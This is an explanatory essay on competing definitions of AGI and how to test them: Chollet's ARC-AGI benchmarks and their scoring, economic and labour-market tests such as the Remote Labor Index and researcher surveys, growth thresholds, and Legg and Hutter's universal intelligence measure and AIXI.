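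### Intelligence as learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet instead defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This definition accounts for the system's priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (the practice it gets) and generalization difficulty (roughly how far the test differs from that practice). Suppose two people learn a card game neither has played before, and one plays it well after five hands and the other after five hundred. They end up equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent on Chollet's definition because she learned far more from each hand.

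A machine's skill can be a poor guide to how well it learns. With enough practice games or built-in knowledge, a system can become excellent at Go while learning very little from each game. Chollet concludes that a fair test must control for built-in knowledge and experience. He also thinks general AI should face the same kind of test as people, starting from similar basic knowledge.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. That doubt seems justified, since an experienced doctor may learn new card games slowly and still make excellent diagnoses, and most people would count her knowledge and judgement as part of her intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* gives points for both. It includes puzzles like Chollet's, but only within reasoning, one of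 its ten abilities.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore treats the two approaches as measuring different quantities. The scores support this view. GPT-5 got more than half marks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scorecard, while GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, scored 0.2 per cent on Chollet's newest test, and both results can be accurate.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet's tests are the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, now run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles use only ideas that people of any background share, such as that objects stay the same when they move. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format and made the rules longer and more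 layered. People take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, without being told the rules or the aim. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what might count as winning, and then plan how to win. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The Foundation published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private for testing. Designers avoid letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and a player pressing keys at random must not win a level more than once in 10,000 tries.

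The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people. For each level, evaluators divide the human number of moves by the system's and square the result. A system that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1 per cent for the level, and thinking time doesn't count. The level scores then combine into a score for the game:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

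Here *n* is the number of levels, *k* is the number the system completed, and *S* is its score on each level, with 0 for any level it didn't complete. Level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The first term is a ceiling, so a system can't make up for unfinished levels by being quicker on the others. In a five-level game, a system that completes three levels at human speed scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. One that completes all five but takes twice as many moves as a person scores 25 per cent. The measure rewards quick learning over eventual success, as Chollet's definition implies it should.

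*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, reports that humans can solve all of them, but this doesn't mean a typical person can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept it if at least two finished, though six or more finished many of the games. The human move count used for each level is close to the median among people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

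That baseline changed soon after release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule, which used the second-best of the ten players and gave no credit for beating that player. By April the Foundation had switched the baseline to a mid-ranked player and allowed a level score of up to 115 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the first published results with 0.37 per cent, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led the revised ones with 0.50 per cent. This difference hardly matters, but near the top of the scale the choice of baseline could determine whether a system counts as matching people.

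Scores below 1 per cent mean the models hardly got past the opening levels. Evaluators stop a run after about five times as many moves as humans take, so a system that finished every level just before the cutoff would still score about 4 per cent.

### How fast the scores rose

| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (2020 competition) | 53.5% (2024 competition) |
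| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition) | 91.25% (2026 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (best model at release) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The competition figures come from entrants who must publish their methods, the ARC-AGI-3 figures come from commercial models, and the score for the games isn't simply the share solved. Even so, the shortening intervals are striking. On ARC-AGI-1, larger language models made little progress for five years, because they mostly reproduced patterns from their training data and every puzzle was new. Scores jumped in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* credits ARC-AGI-1 with identifying that change when no other benchmark did.

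*Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the winning team, reports that four teams passed the 85 per cent mark on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026, less than two years after the test's release. No team had reached that mark in the two previous competitions. The best entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, ran without internet access on open-source AI. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, puts the winning score in the separate competition for the games at 72.56 per cent. The Foundation suspects that some commercial models did well on the first two versions of the test partly because they had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles.

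The Foundation tries to keep human help out of its official ARC-AGI-3 results. When researchers at Duke University gave Opus 4.6 a harness designed with some of the public games in mind, its score on one game rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent, which shows that the model could read the screen and use the controls. On an unfamiliar game it scored 0 with or without the harness, so the researchers' strategy didn't carry over. The Foundation argues that a general system shouldn't need such help, since people play the games at its testing centre without any.

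Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement on the games would be real progress towards AGI. By that standard, the rise from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in less than six months was real progress.

### When nobody can write the next test

The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't treat full marks on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the purpose of the series is to measure the "residual gap" between current systems and AGI. The Foundation calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". When systems close the part of it that one version measures, the Foundation builds a new version. This approach implies that AGI has arrived when people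 can no longer devise a task that is easy for them but hard for AI.

This has advantages over a scorecard. It needs no list of abilities, weights or rule for combining them. Developers can't train for the next test because it doesn't exist yet. The method is to keep setting new tests as AI passes the old ones, which can look like moving the goalposts. Anyone with a good idea for a puzzle can take part.

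This criterion has the same problem as Morris and colleagues' levels, where a single task can rule a level out. Failing to find such a task, however many times, can't prove that the criterion has been met, because it also covers tasks nobody has thought of yet. Events in early 2026 came close to showing how these failures can mislead. Before the Foundation released its games, the leading models were easily passing existing reasoning tests, and the Foundation knew of no other general test of this kind that they hadn't saturated. The best model scored half a per cent on the games.

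Sampling can sometimes support a claim of this type. If evaluators drew 300 tasks at random from a fixed pool and a system failed none, they could be about 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than one in a hundred of the rest. But there is no fixed pool of everything people find easy. A search for new tasks can also fail because the searchers run out of ideas or money. The Foundation set up its own game studio, tested 414 candidate games on people to arrive at 135, and found that thinking up new ones was often the hardest part.

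The criterion also needs a cut-off for "easy". The Foundation accepts a game that two people in ten can finish. If it required nine in ten, far fewer games would qualify, and the gap would appear to close sooner even if the machines had not improved. Running out of tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI would also meet only part of the Foundation's definition, which includes hard skills that people can learn, such as surgery. A system might beat people at every simple game and still learn surgery more slowly than a medical student.

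Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, sketch how their puzzle-solving program might extend to "ARC-AGI-4", a test of "open-ended innovation". The ARC Prize Foundation's announcements don't yet mention ARC-AGI-4. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, describes three generations of the benchmark and says only that the benchmarks must advance as AI does. If the next version tests innovation, its designers may struggle to keep it easy for ordinary people.

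Any date fixed by this criterion is provisional. If designers give up in 2028 and announce that AGI has arrived, and in 2029 someone writes a game that children finish in ten minutes but the 2028 system can't play, then that system had never met the criterion. A rule that could be confirmed would have to limit the search in advance, as Legg does when he gives his testers a month or two. Evidence can settle whether a particular team with a particular budget found such a task in two months, but if it found none, a better team might have.

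## Doing the work people are paid for

Employers pay people to do much of their work because no machine can yet do it well enough, though some of it stays with people because of the law, habit or customers who prefer a human being. Economic definitions therefore count AI as having reached its full potential when it can do the work that employers now pay people for, or when it has changed the economy by doing so.

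Measures based on paid work are appealing partly because they track what makes AI matter to most people. Nearly everyone will care if a machine can do their job, but few will care if it passes a test of short-term memory. Markets also test ability on a larger scale than any laboratory could. Thousands of customers try a product on their own problems, risk their own money, and stop paying if it doesn't work. Developers can't train on these problems in advance, because nobody knows what customers will want next month.

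Wages also offer a way to weight different abilities. With a scorecard of ten abilities, someone has to decide whether memory matters as much as vision. Wages already show how much people will pay for an hour of surgery or filing, based on millions of transactions. They aren't neutral weights, though, because pay depends on how scarce a skill is as well as how useful it is, and wages count an hour of childcare by a nanny but not by a parent.

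### From one job to most jobs

The narrowest economic test covers one job at a time. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes giving a computer the tools a remote worker would have, including internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge then designs several days of work, such as training the computer as a call-centre operator and then having it take calls and respond to feedback. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

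Ng calls this the Turing-AGI Test. As in Turing's game, the judge can ask for anything, but the machine no longer has to deceive anyone. Ng reports that machines in the Loebner Prize, a contest that put Turing's game into practice, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. The judge also keeps the test plan secret, so developers can't tune their models to it.

Ng argues that a real AGI would surely be able to do a job as well as a person one might hire. An AGI would therefore have to pass the test, but passing doesn't prove that a system is AGI. A system that handles calls well may be hopeless at bookkeeping, yet Ng would be happy for a company whose system passed to say it had built AGI. Evaluators could fix this by running the test many times with judges who choose very different jobs.

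In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford University, proposed an "employment test" that measures AI's progress by what fraction of people's ordinary jobs machines can do acceptably. The test leaves open whether to count workers, job titles or pay, and how high a fraction is enough.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. Mann would count AI as transformative once it can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The weighting can change the result. In an economy with two programmers on $150,000 a year and eight care workers on $35,000, an AI that could do only the programmers' work would cover 20 per cent of the jobs but about 52 per cent of the pay. It would meet Mann's threshold even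 though it could not do most workers' jobs.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" excludes tools that need a person to guide them through the job. "Outperform" excludes systems that only equal people, whereas Sarma and colleagues use an otherwise similar definition that accepts work "at or above human level". "Most" has the same ambiguity as Nilsson's fraction. Fletcher and Khan regard company definitions as political instruments that draw attention to the abilities a company wants to sell. They consider the most purely economic definition to be the $100 billion in profits that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used as a test.

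The set of valuable work also changes as machines improve. In 1800 most American workers farmed, and machines now do most of that work with a few people running them. Machines would score well today on a list of economically valuable work from 1800, but farm machinery isn't AGI. People moved into other paid work, and the list grew. A definition of this kind therefore needs a base year. Without one, AI could keep taking over whatever work is valuable at the time and never reach "most".

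### Every task and every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers use the broadest definitions. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked separately about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labor, which covers every occupation. Both require machines that can do the work better and more cheaply than people. They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, in which being human is itself an advantage.

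HLMI and full automation of labor are nearly the same condition. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one long and complicated task, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The reverse is less certain because people do many things that nobody pays for. Taken literally, the definitions imply that full automation should come no later than HLMI. But the combined forecasts give a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later.

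Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They suggest that the way they asked the questions may explain it, or that researchers see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the other question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate may well choose a later date for all jobs.

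The pattern has lasted through four surveys.

| Survey taken in | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, introduced in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10 per cent of the recipients replied. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. The forecasts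 were also 21 months old when published. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts' forecasts for the last 18 months had been too slow, which is a reason to suspect that 2042 is too late.

The wording of the question can change the forecast date even when the definition stays the same. In 2023 half the respondents were given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the chance of HLMI by each. The other half were given chances of 10, 50 and 90 per cent and estimated the number of years until HLMI reached each one. The 50 per cent point was 34 years away for the first group and 17 for the second, or roughly 2057 and 2040. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that turning such answers into one date also requires judgement, both in fitting a probability curve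 to each person's few answers and in combining the curves.

Even careful readers have disagreed about what full automation of labor means. Sarma and colleagues say it requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the question's wording rules out a deployment requirement. If some respondents made the same assumption, they were forecasting when companies would replace every worker, which would help explain why their dates were so much later.

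### Marking AI against professionals

Both conditions are too far off to test directly, but researchers can give AI systems samples of paid work and compare the results with what professionals produced. GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, does this for 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which include drafting a legal brief and preparing a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

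The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The two organizations recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours there, and bought samples of work they had already done for clients. They collected more from other sources. After several rounds of checks they had 240 projects, each with a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the finished product a professional had delivered. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

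An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Trained evaluators then compare its version with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. They judge the work as a whole because a design can satisfy every item on a detailed marking scheme and still fall below professional standards. Two evaluators agree more than 94 per cent of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

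In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues described AI models as near human parity on the kinds of work that GDPval covers, but the best agent on their own index had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. By early 2026 the leader, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had reached 4.17 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates the update to July 2026, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give Fable 5's score as 16.1 per cent, a difference of less than one project in 240.

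Some of the disagreement between the tests comes from the type of work. Language models are best at writing, web research and office tasks, which make up a small part of the freelance projects. Many of those projects require a three-dimensional model or a video. Job size also matters. Suppose a project has ten parts, the client will reject it if any part is wrong, and success on one part doesn't affect the others. An agent that gets each part right 69 per cent of the time completes about 2.5 per cent of such projects. At 83 per cent it completes about 16 per cent, and at 95 per cent it completes 60 per cent. An agent can therefore do most parts of a job well and still rarely complete it, and modest improvements on each part can make little visible difference at first and then produce a sudden jump.

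A third test supports this reading. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, drawn from 55 industries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, at 45.9 per cent, followed by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 43.4 and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6. Gemini passed only four more tasks than GPT-6 Astra. Gemini's average score is 77.4 per cent, which suggests that many of its failures were near misses.

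| Test | Unit of work | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | one piece of professional work | graders rate it against an expert's version | near parity (2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | a complete freelance project | a client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | a long professional task | it produces a verifiable outcome | 45.9% |

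These figures don't measure the share of paid work that AI can do. The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to people, and work that takes time to show results, such as search-engine marketing. Even a perfect score would leave out much of what a freelancer does, including finding out what the client really wants. But a system could match human freelancers while scoring below 100 per cent, because if a second freelancer of equal skill did all 240 projects, evaluators would presumably prefer the original work in some cases.

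The automation rate also counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 building design as one project each. The median price is $200, so the cheaper half of the projects are worth at most $24,000 of the roughly $144,000 total. An agent that completed only those would have an automation rate of 50 per cent but earn at most a sixth of the money. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also define "autoflation", the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each project. For example, a set might contain a $200 project and an $800 project, of which an AI can do only the smaller, for $10. The cost then falls from $1,000 to $810, so autoflation is 19 per cent even though the automation rate is 50 per cent.

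The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent is large enough to be convincing despite these doubts, although not all of it comes from better models. The Center for AI Safety paired newer models with stronger harnesses, and the index lets developers choose their own harnesses. This is reasonable for a test of paid work, since an employer would also use the best software available.

### The whole economy

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the whole economy, so testing for it requires choosing a statistic and a threshold. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, for the funder Open Philanthropy, used growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year doubles in less than three years, compared with 23 years at 3 per cent.

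A growth threshold can be checked against figures that governments already publish, without a list of tasks or a panel of judges. It has to apply to the world or a large economy, because a small country can grow that fast for other reasons. Guyana's output rose by more than 60 per cent in 2022 because of offshore oil. Growth can also stay low even when AI is extremely capable, for two reasons that can be shown with simple arithmetic.

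The first is bottlenecks. If AI speeds up only some of the work, the rest limits the total:

$$\text{output multiple} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Here *s* is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and *k* is how many times faster that work becomes. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic survey in which 26 per cent of American adults who use AI at work said that it cuts a task it suits to a quarter of the time or less. If AI cuts half of a worker's job to a quarter of the time, her eight-hour day shrinks to five hours, with four for the unchanged half and one for the other, so she can produce 1.6 times as much. If AI did its half instantly, she could produce at most twice as much. If it did 80 per cent of the job instantly, she could produce five times as much.

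The second reason is slow adoption. Suppose, for illustration, that computer work makes up 40 per cent of the labour in an economy, and AI learns to do all of it instantly and for free. Output can then rise by at most 67 per cent, even if everyone whose work disappears moves into the remaining work. How fast output grows depends on how long companies take to reorganize.

| Time until every company has switched | Extra growth per year |
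|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% |
| 10 years | 5.2% |
| 30 years | 1.7% |

This AI does all computer work perfectly, but even with a two-year switch it adds slightly less than 30 per cent a year. The extra growth stops when the switch ends. If the switch takes thirty years, someone who used the growth rate to tell whether AI had arrived would conclude that very little had happened.

People who expect explosive growth reply that AI will reduce the bottlenecks too. Systems that do research could design robots for the physical work and better AI for everything else, so that *s* keeps rising. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about a version of this argument, in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly right. The median estimates were a 20 per cent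 chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. So researchers who mostly believe in large effects still expect a delay between the ability and its results.

Forecasts for the nearer future are lower. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that economists, technology workers and professional forecasters think very fast AI progress could bring American growth to levels last seen in the Second World War, with a smaller share of people working or looking for work. American output never grew by as much as 20 per cent in a single year of that war, so growth at those levels would still fall short of a 30 per cent threshold.

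Labour's share of income, the part of a country's income that goes to workers rather than to owners of land and capital, is another possible threshold. If machines could do all work more cheaply than people, that share should shrink towards zero. But it may fall only very late. Suppose a kitchen takes an hour to design and an hour to fit, and each hour costs $40 in wages. If AI learns to do the design for $1, the kitchen costs $41, and workers still receive $40 of that, or 98 per cent, although a machine does half the work. If AI then learns to do the fitting for $1 as well, the workers' share drops straight to zero.

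The example assumes that every kitchen needs both hours. If customers would accept more design and less fitting, labour's share of income would fall sooner. That share can also fall because a few companies gain the power to raise prices, so a drop alone would not show that AI was the cause. Even so, a stable share is weak evidence that machines can do little of the work.

### What AI could do or what people use it for

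Supporters of economic definitions disagree over whether a threshold should count the work AI could do or the work it does. The 2026 evidence differs depending on which is counted. In July, Fable 5 could do about 16 per cent of freelance projects. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market that month. The two findings are compatible, since the first is about ability and the second about consequences.

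The companies that build AI have gone furthest in using it. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. These are a company's figures about its own product. Anthropic would be well past a threshold of "most of the work" if that meant approved code, but still far short of it if that meant research done with only high-level supervision.

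Code is an intermediate product. Customers buy finished software, and a company could write five times as much code without releasing more programs if testing, design and decisions about what to build took as long as before. A measure of released software that people keep using would come closer to what an economic definition is meant to capture. It would also rise more slowly than a count of lines, because output grows more slowly than the speed of individual tasks.

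Sacher and colleagues found that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. Some of this gap must come from differences in their jobs, since programming is what AI does best, and some may come from working for a company that sells AI. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect unemployment.

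Forecasts of use are modest by comparison. Portfolio reports that a panel of experts expects generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10 per cent. Assisting with an hour of work is also much less than doing all of it.

A threshold based on what AI could do can be very hard to check. The survey definition of full automation requires only that machines *could be built* for each occupation. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could manage it in less than a year, whether or not any of them tries. AI could pass such a threshold before anyone had built the machines. Work that customers already pay AI to do is firmer evidence. If an AI has kept a company's accounts for three years and the company has passed its audits, that shows AI can keep those accounts.

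A system's absence from a job is much weaker evidence that it can't do the work, because a law or a manager's prejudice can keep a capable system out. Mann's hidden hire removes the prejudice, so it comes closer to measuring ability through a market decision. But the result still depends on cost, because "better and more cheaply" makes the price of computing part of the definition. A system that keeps books perfectly for $50 an hour doesn't count while a bookkeeper charges $30, but it does if its price falls to $20, even though its ability hasn't changed.

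Ability is a better measure of AI's potential than use, though successful use is the best evidence of ability. A government planning for unemployment has more reason to track use directly, because machines displace workers only when they are used. If people always want human jurors or nurses, AI could reach full automation as measured by ability while everybody still had a job, but it would never get there as measured by use, however good the machines became.

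## Reaching the limits of what any machine could do

Employers pay for what people can already do, so a machine could do every job in the economy and still fall far short of what machines could become. Taken literally, "full potential" means a level of ability that no machine could exceed. That level wouldn't change when people got better tools or invented new jobs, and nobody would have to choose which people to compare machines with. But someone would have to define it and explain how to tell when a machine is near it.

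### Why human ability is probably not the ceiling

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and starts learning from scratch in every generation. Machines have none of these limits. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists advantages of machines that grow as computers get faster. A language model can take in several books in seconds. Engineers can speed up its processing, enlarge its working memory or move it to better hardware. They can also copy it with everything it has learned, and identical copies can pool their learning directly. If a hospital ran a thousand copies of one diagnostic system and one copy encountered a rare disease, all thousand could learn from the case.

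Falling prices strengthen the argument. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four a year. At that rate, a system that matched a skilled worker for $1,000 an hour would cost about $1 an hour five years later, and its owner could run a thousand copies for the original price. Even if no copy improved, the copies together might do things that no person could, much as a company can design an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone. Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI is unlikely to stop near human level, at least if groups of systems count.

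Progress may slow for several reasons. Today's models learn largely from human writing, and developers may run out of high-quality text later this decade. Machines far surpassed people at chess and Go, but in those games a program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who won. A new medicine or law can't be judged so quickly. Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people take in and give out information so slowly that they have to form compact models of the world, and that machines may never need to. These arguments suggest that some abilities will be hard for machines to acquire, but not that machines can't exceed the human level. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had produced the most capable minds that physics and mathematics allow.

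### A formula for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), this definition is among the closest to a consensus that covers machines as well as people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned it into a formula with a maximum value.

They describe any task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins each turn, and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. It keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but if the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Chess, an exam or a day's work also fits this pattern.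 The agent's overall score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

π is the agent and μ is one environment. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, so the weight 2 to the power of −*K* halves with every extra bit. The sum Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

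*E* contains infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter couldn't weight them all equally. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. But without some weighting, there is no answer to Goertzel's point that every real system is better at some problems than at others.

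This invented example has only two environments. The coin game has a 3-bit program, so its weight is 1/8, and chess has a 5-bit program, so its weight is 1/32. Real programs would be much longer.

| Agent | Reward in coin game | Reward in chess | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General learner | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.125 |
| Chess specialist | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.056 |

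The learner scores higher even though the specialist plays perfect chess. Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps count of which actions have been rewarded, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. The weights also make hard tasks barely count. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have programs longer than 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those with programs of 100 bits or fewer.

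### The best possible agent

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical design that Hutter introduced in 2000. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it lowers the probability of descriptions that predicted something else. Before each action, it considers every possible future under every remaining description and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It tries unfamiliar actions when what it learns is likely to bring more reward later than it gives up now.

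"Full potential" can be defined exactly as a universal intelligence equal to AIXI's. This also avoids a problem with definitions that require a machine to solve everything. Majumdar points out that an unrestricted set of tasks includes some that no computer can do, such as predicting for every program whether it will ever stop. If a definition leaves those tasks out, its meaning depends entirely on which tasks are excluded. AIXI only has to achieve the best average performance, so it can be the best possible agent without succeeding everywhere.

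The agent that performs best on average isn't the best at any particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which begins with no knowledge of roads, while Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, reply that AIXI is a way of learning, so a fair comparison with a trained model would first give AIXI the same training data. AIXI would then eventually beat any more specialized method as the range of tasks widened.

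### What nobody can compute

No general method can calculate *K*. Finding a 40-bit program for an environment shows that *K* is at most 40. Showing that no shorter program would do requires running every shorter one, roughly a trillion of them, and checking its output. Some would run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones. Without *K*, nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence or build AIXI, which would need impossible amounts of computing power even with *K*.

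Real programs can get as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this with a program that looks up AIXI's actions in a table for the first thousand steps, or the first billion, and then does anything at all. The later steps hardly matter because rewards far in the future count for so little. But nobody knows how to calculate what belongs in the table. On this definition, machines can approach full potential without ever reaching it, and nobody could measure how near they were.

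### The choice of reference machine

*K* also depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". Chess needs a long program in most languages but a short one in a language with a built-in command for moving a knight. In the example with two environments, a language that described chess in 2 bits and the coin game in 6 would reverse the result, with the specialist scoring 0.253 and the learner 0.114.

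A translator program can convert one language into another, so changing the language changes *K* by no more than the translator's length. That difference is small compared with the complexity of a long text, but *K* is an exponent in the formula for intelligence, so a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple.

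Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can have the largest possible effect on an agent's score, even for AIXI. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can never return. In one possible world, the left door leads to the maximum reward forever and the right door to nothing. In the other, the doors are swapped, so no agent can do well in both. If the language assigns these worlds weights of 1/8 and 1/32, AIXI goes left. If another language makes the second world more probable, an AIXI built with that language goes right. Measured with the first language, it then scores a quarter of what the first AIXI does. With a sufficiently biased language, the perfect agent by one measure scores close to the minimum by another.

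In a related proof, the choice of language makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from a fixed routine will permanently end all reward. AIXI therefore follows the routine as long as the reward is reasonably good, and never learns that this belief is false. For some languages, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible intelligence score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

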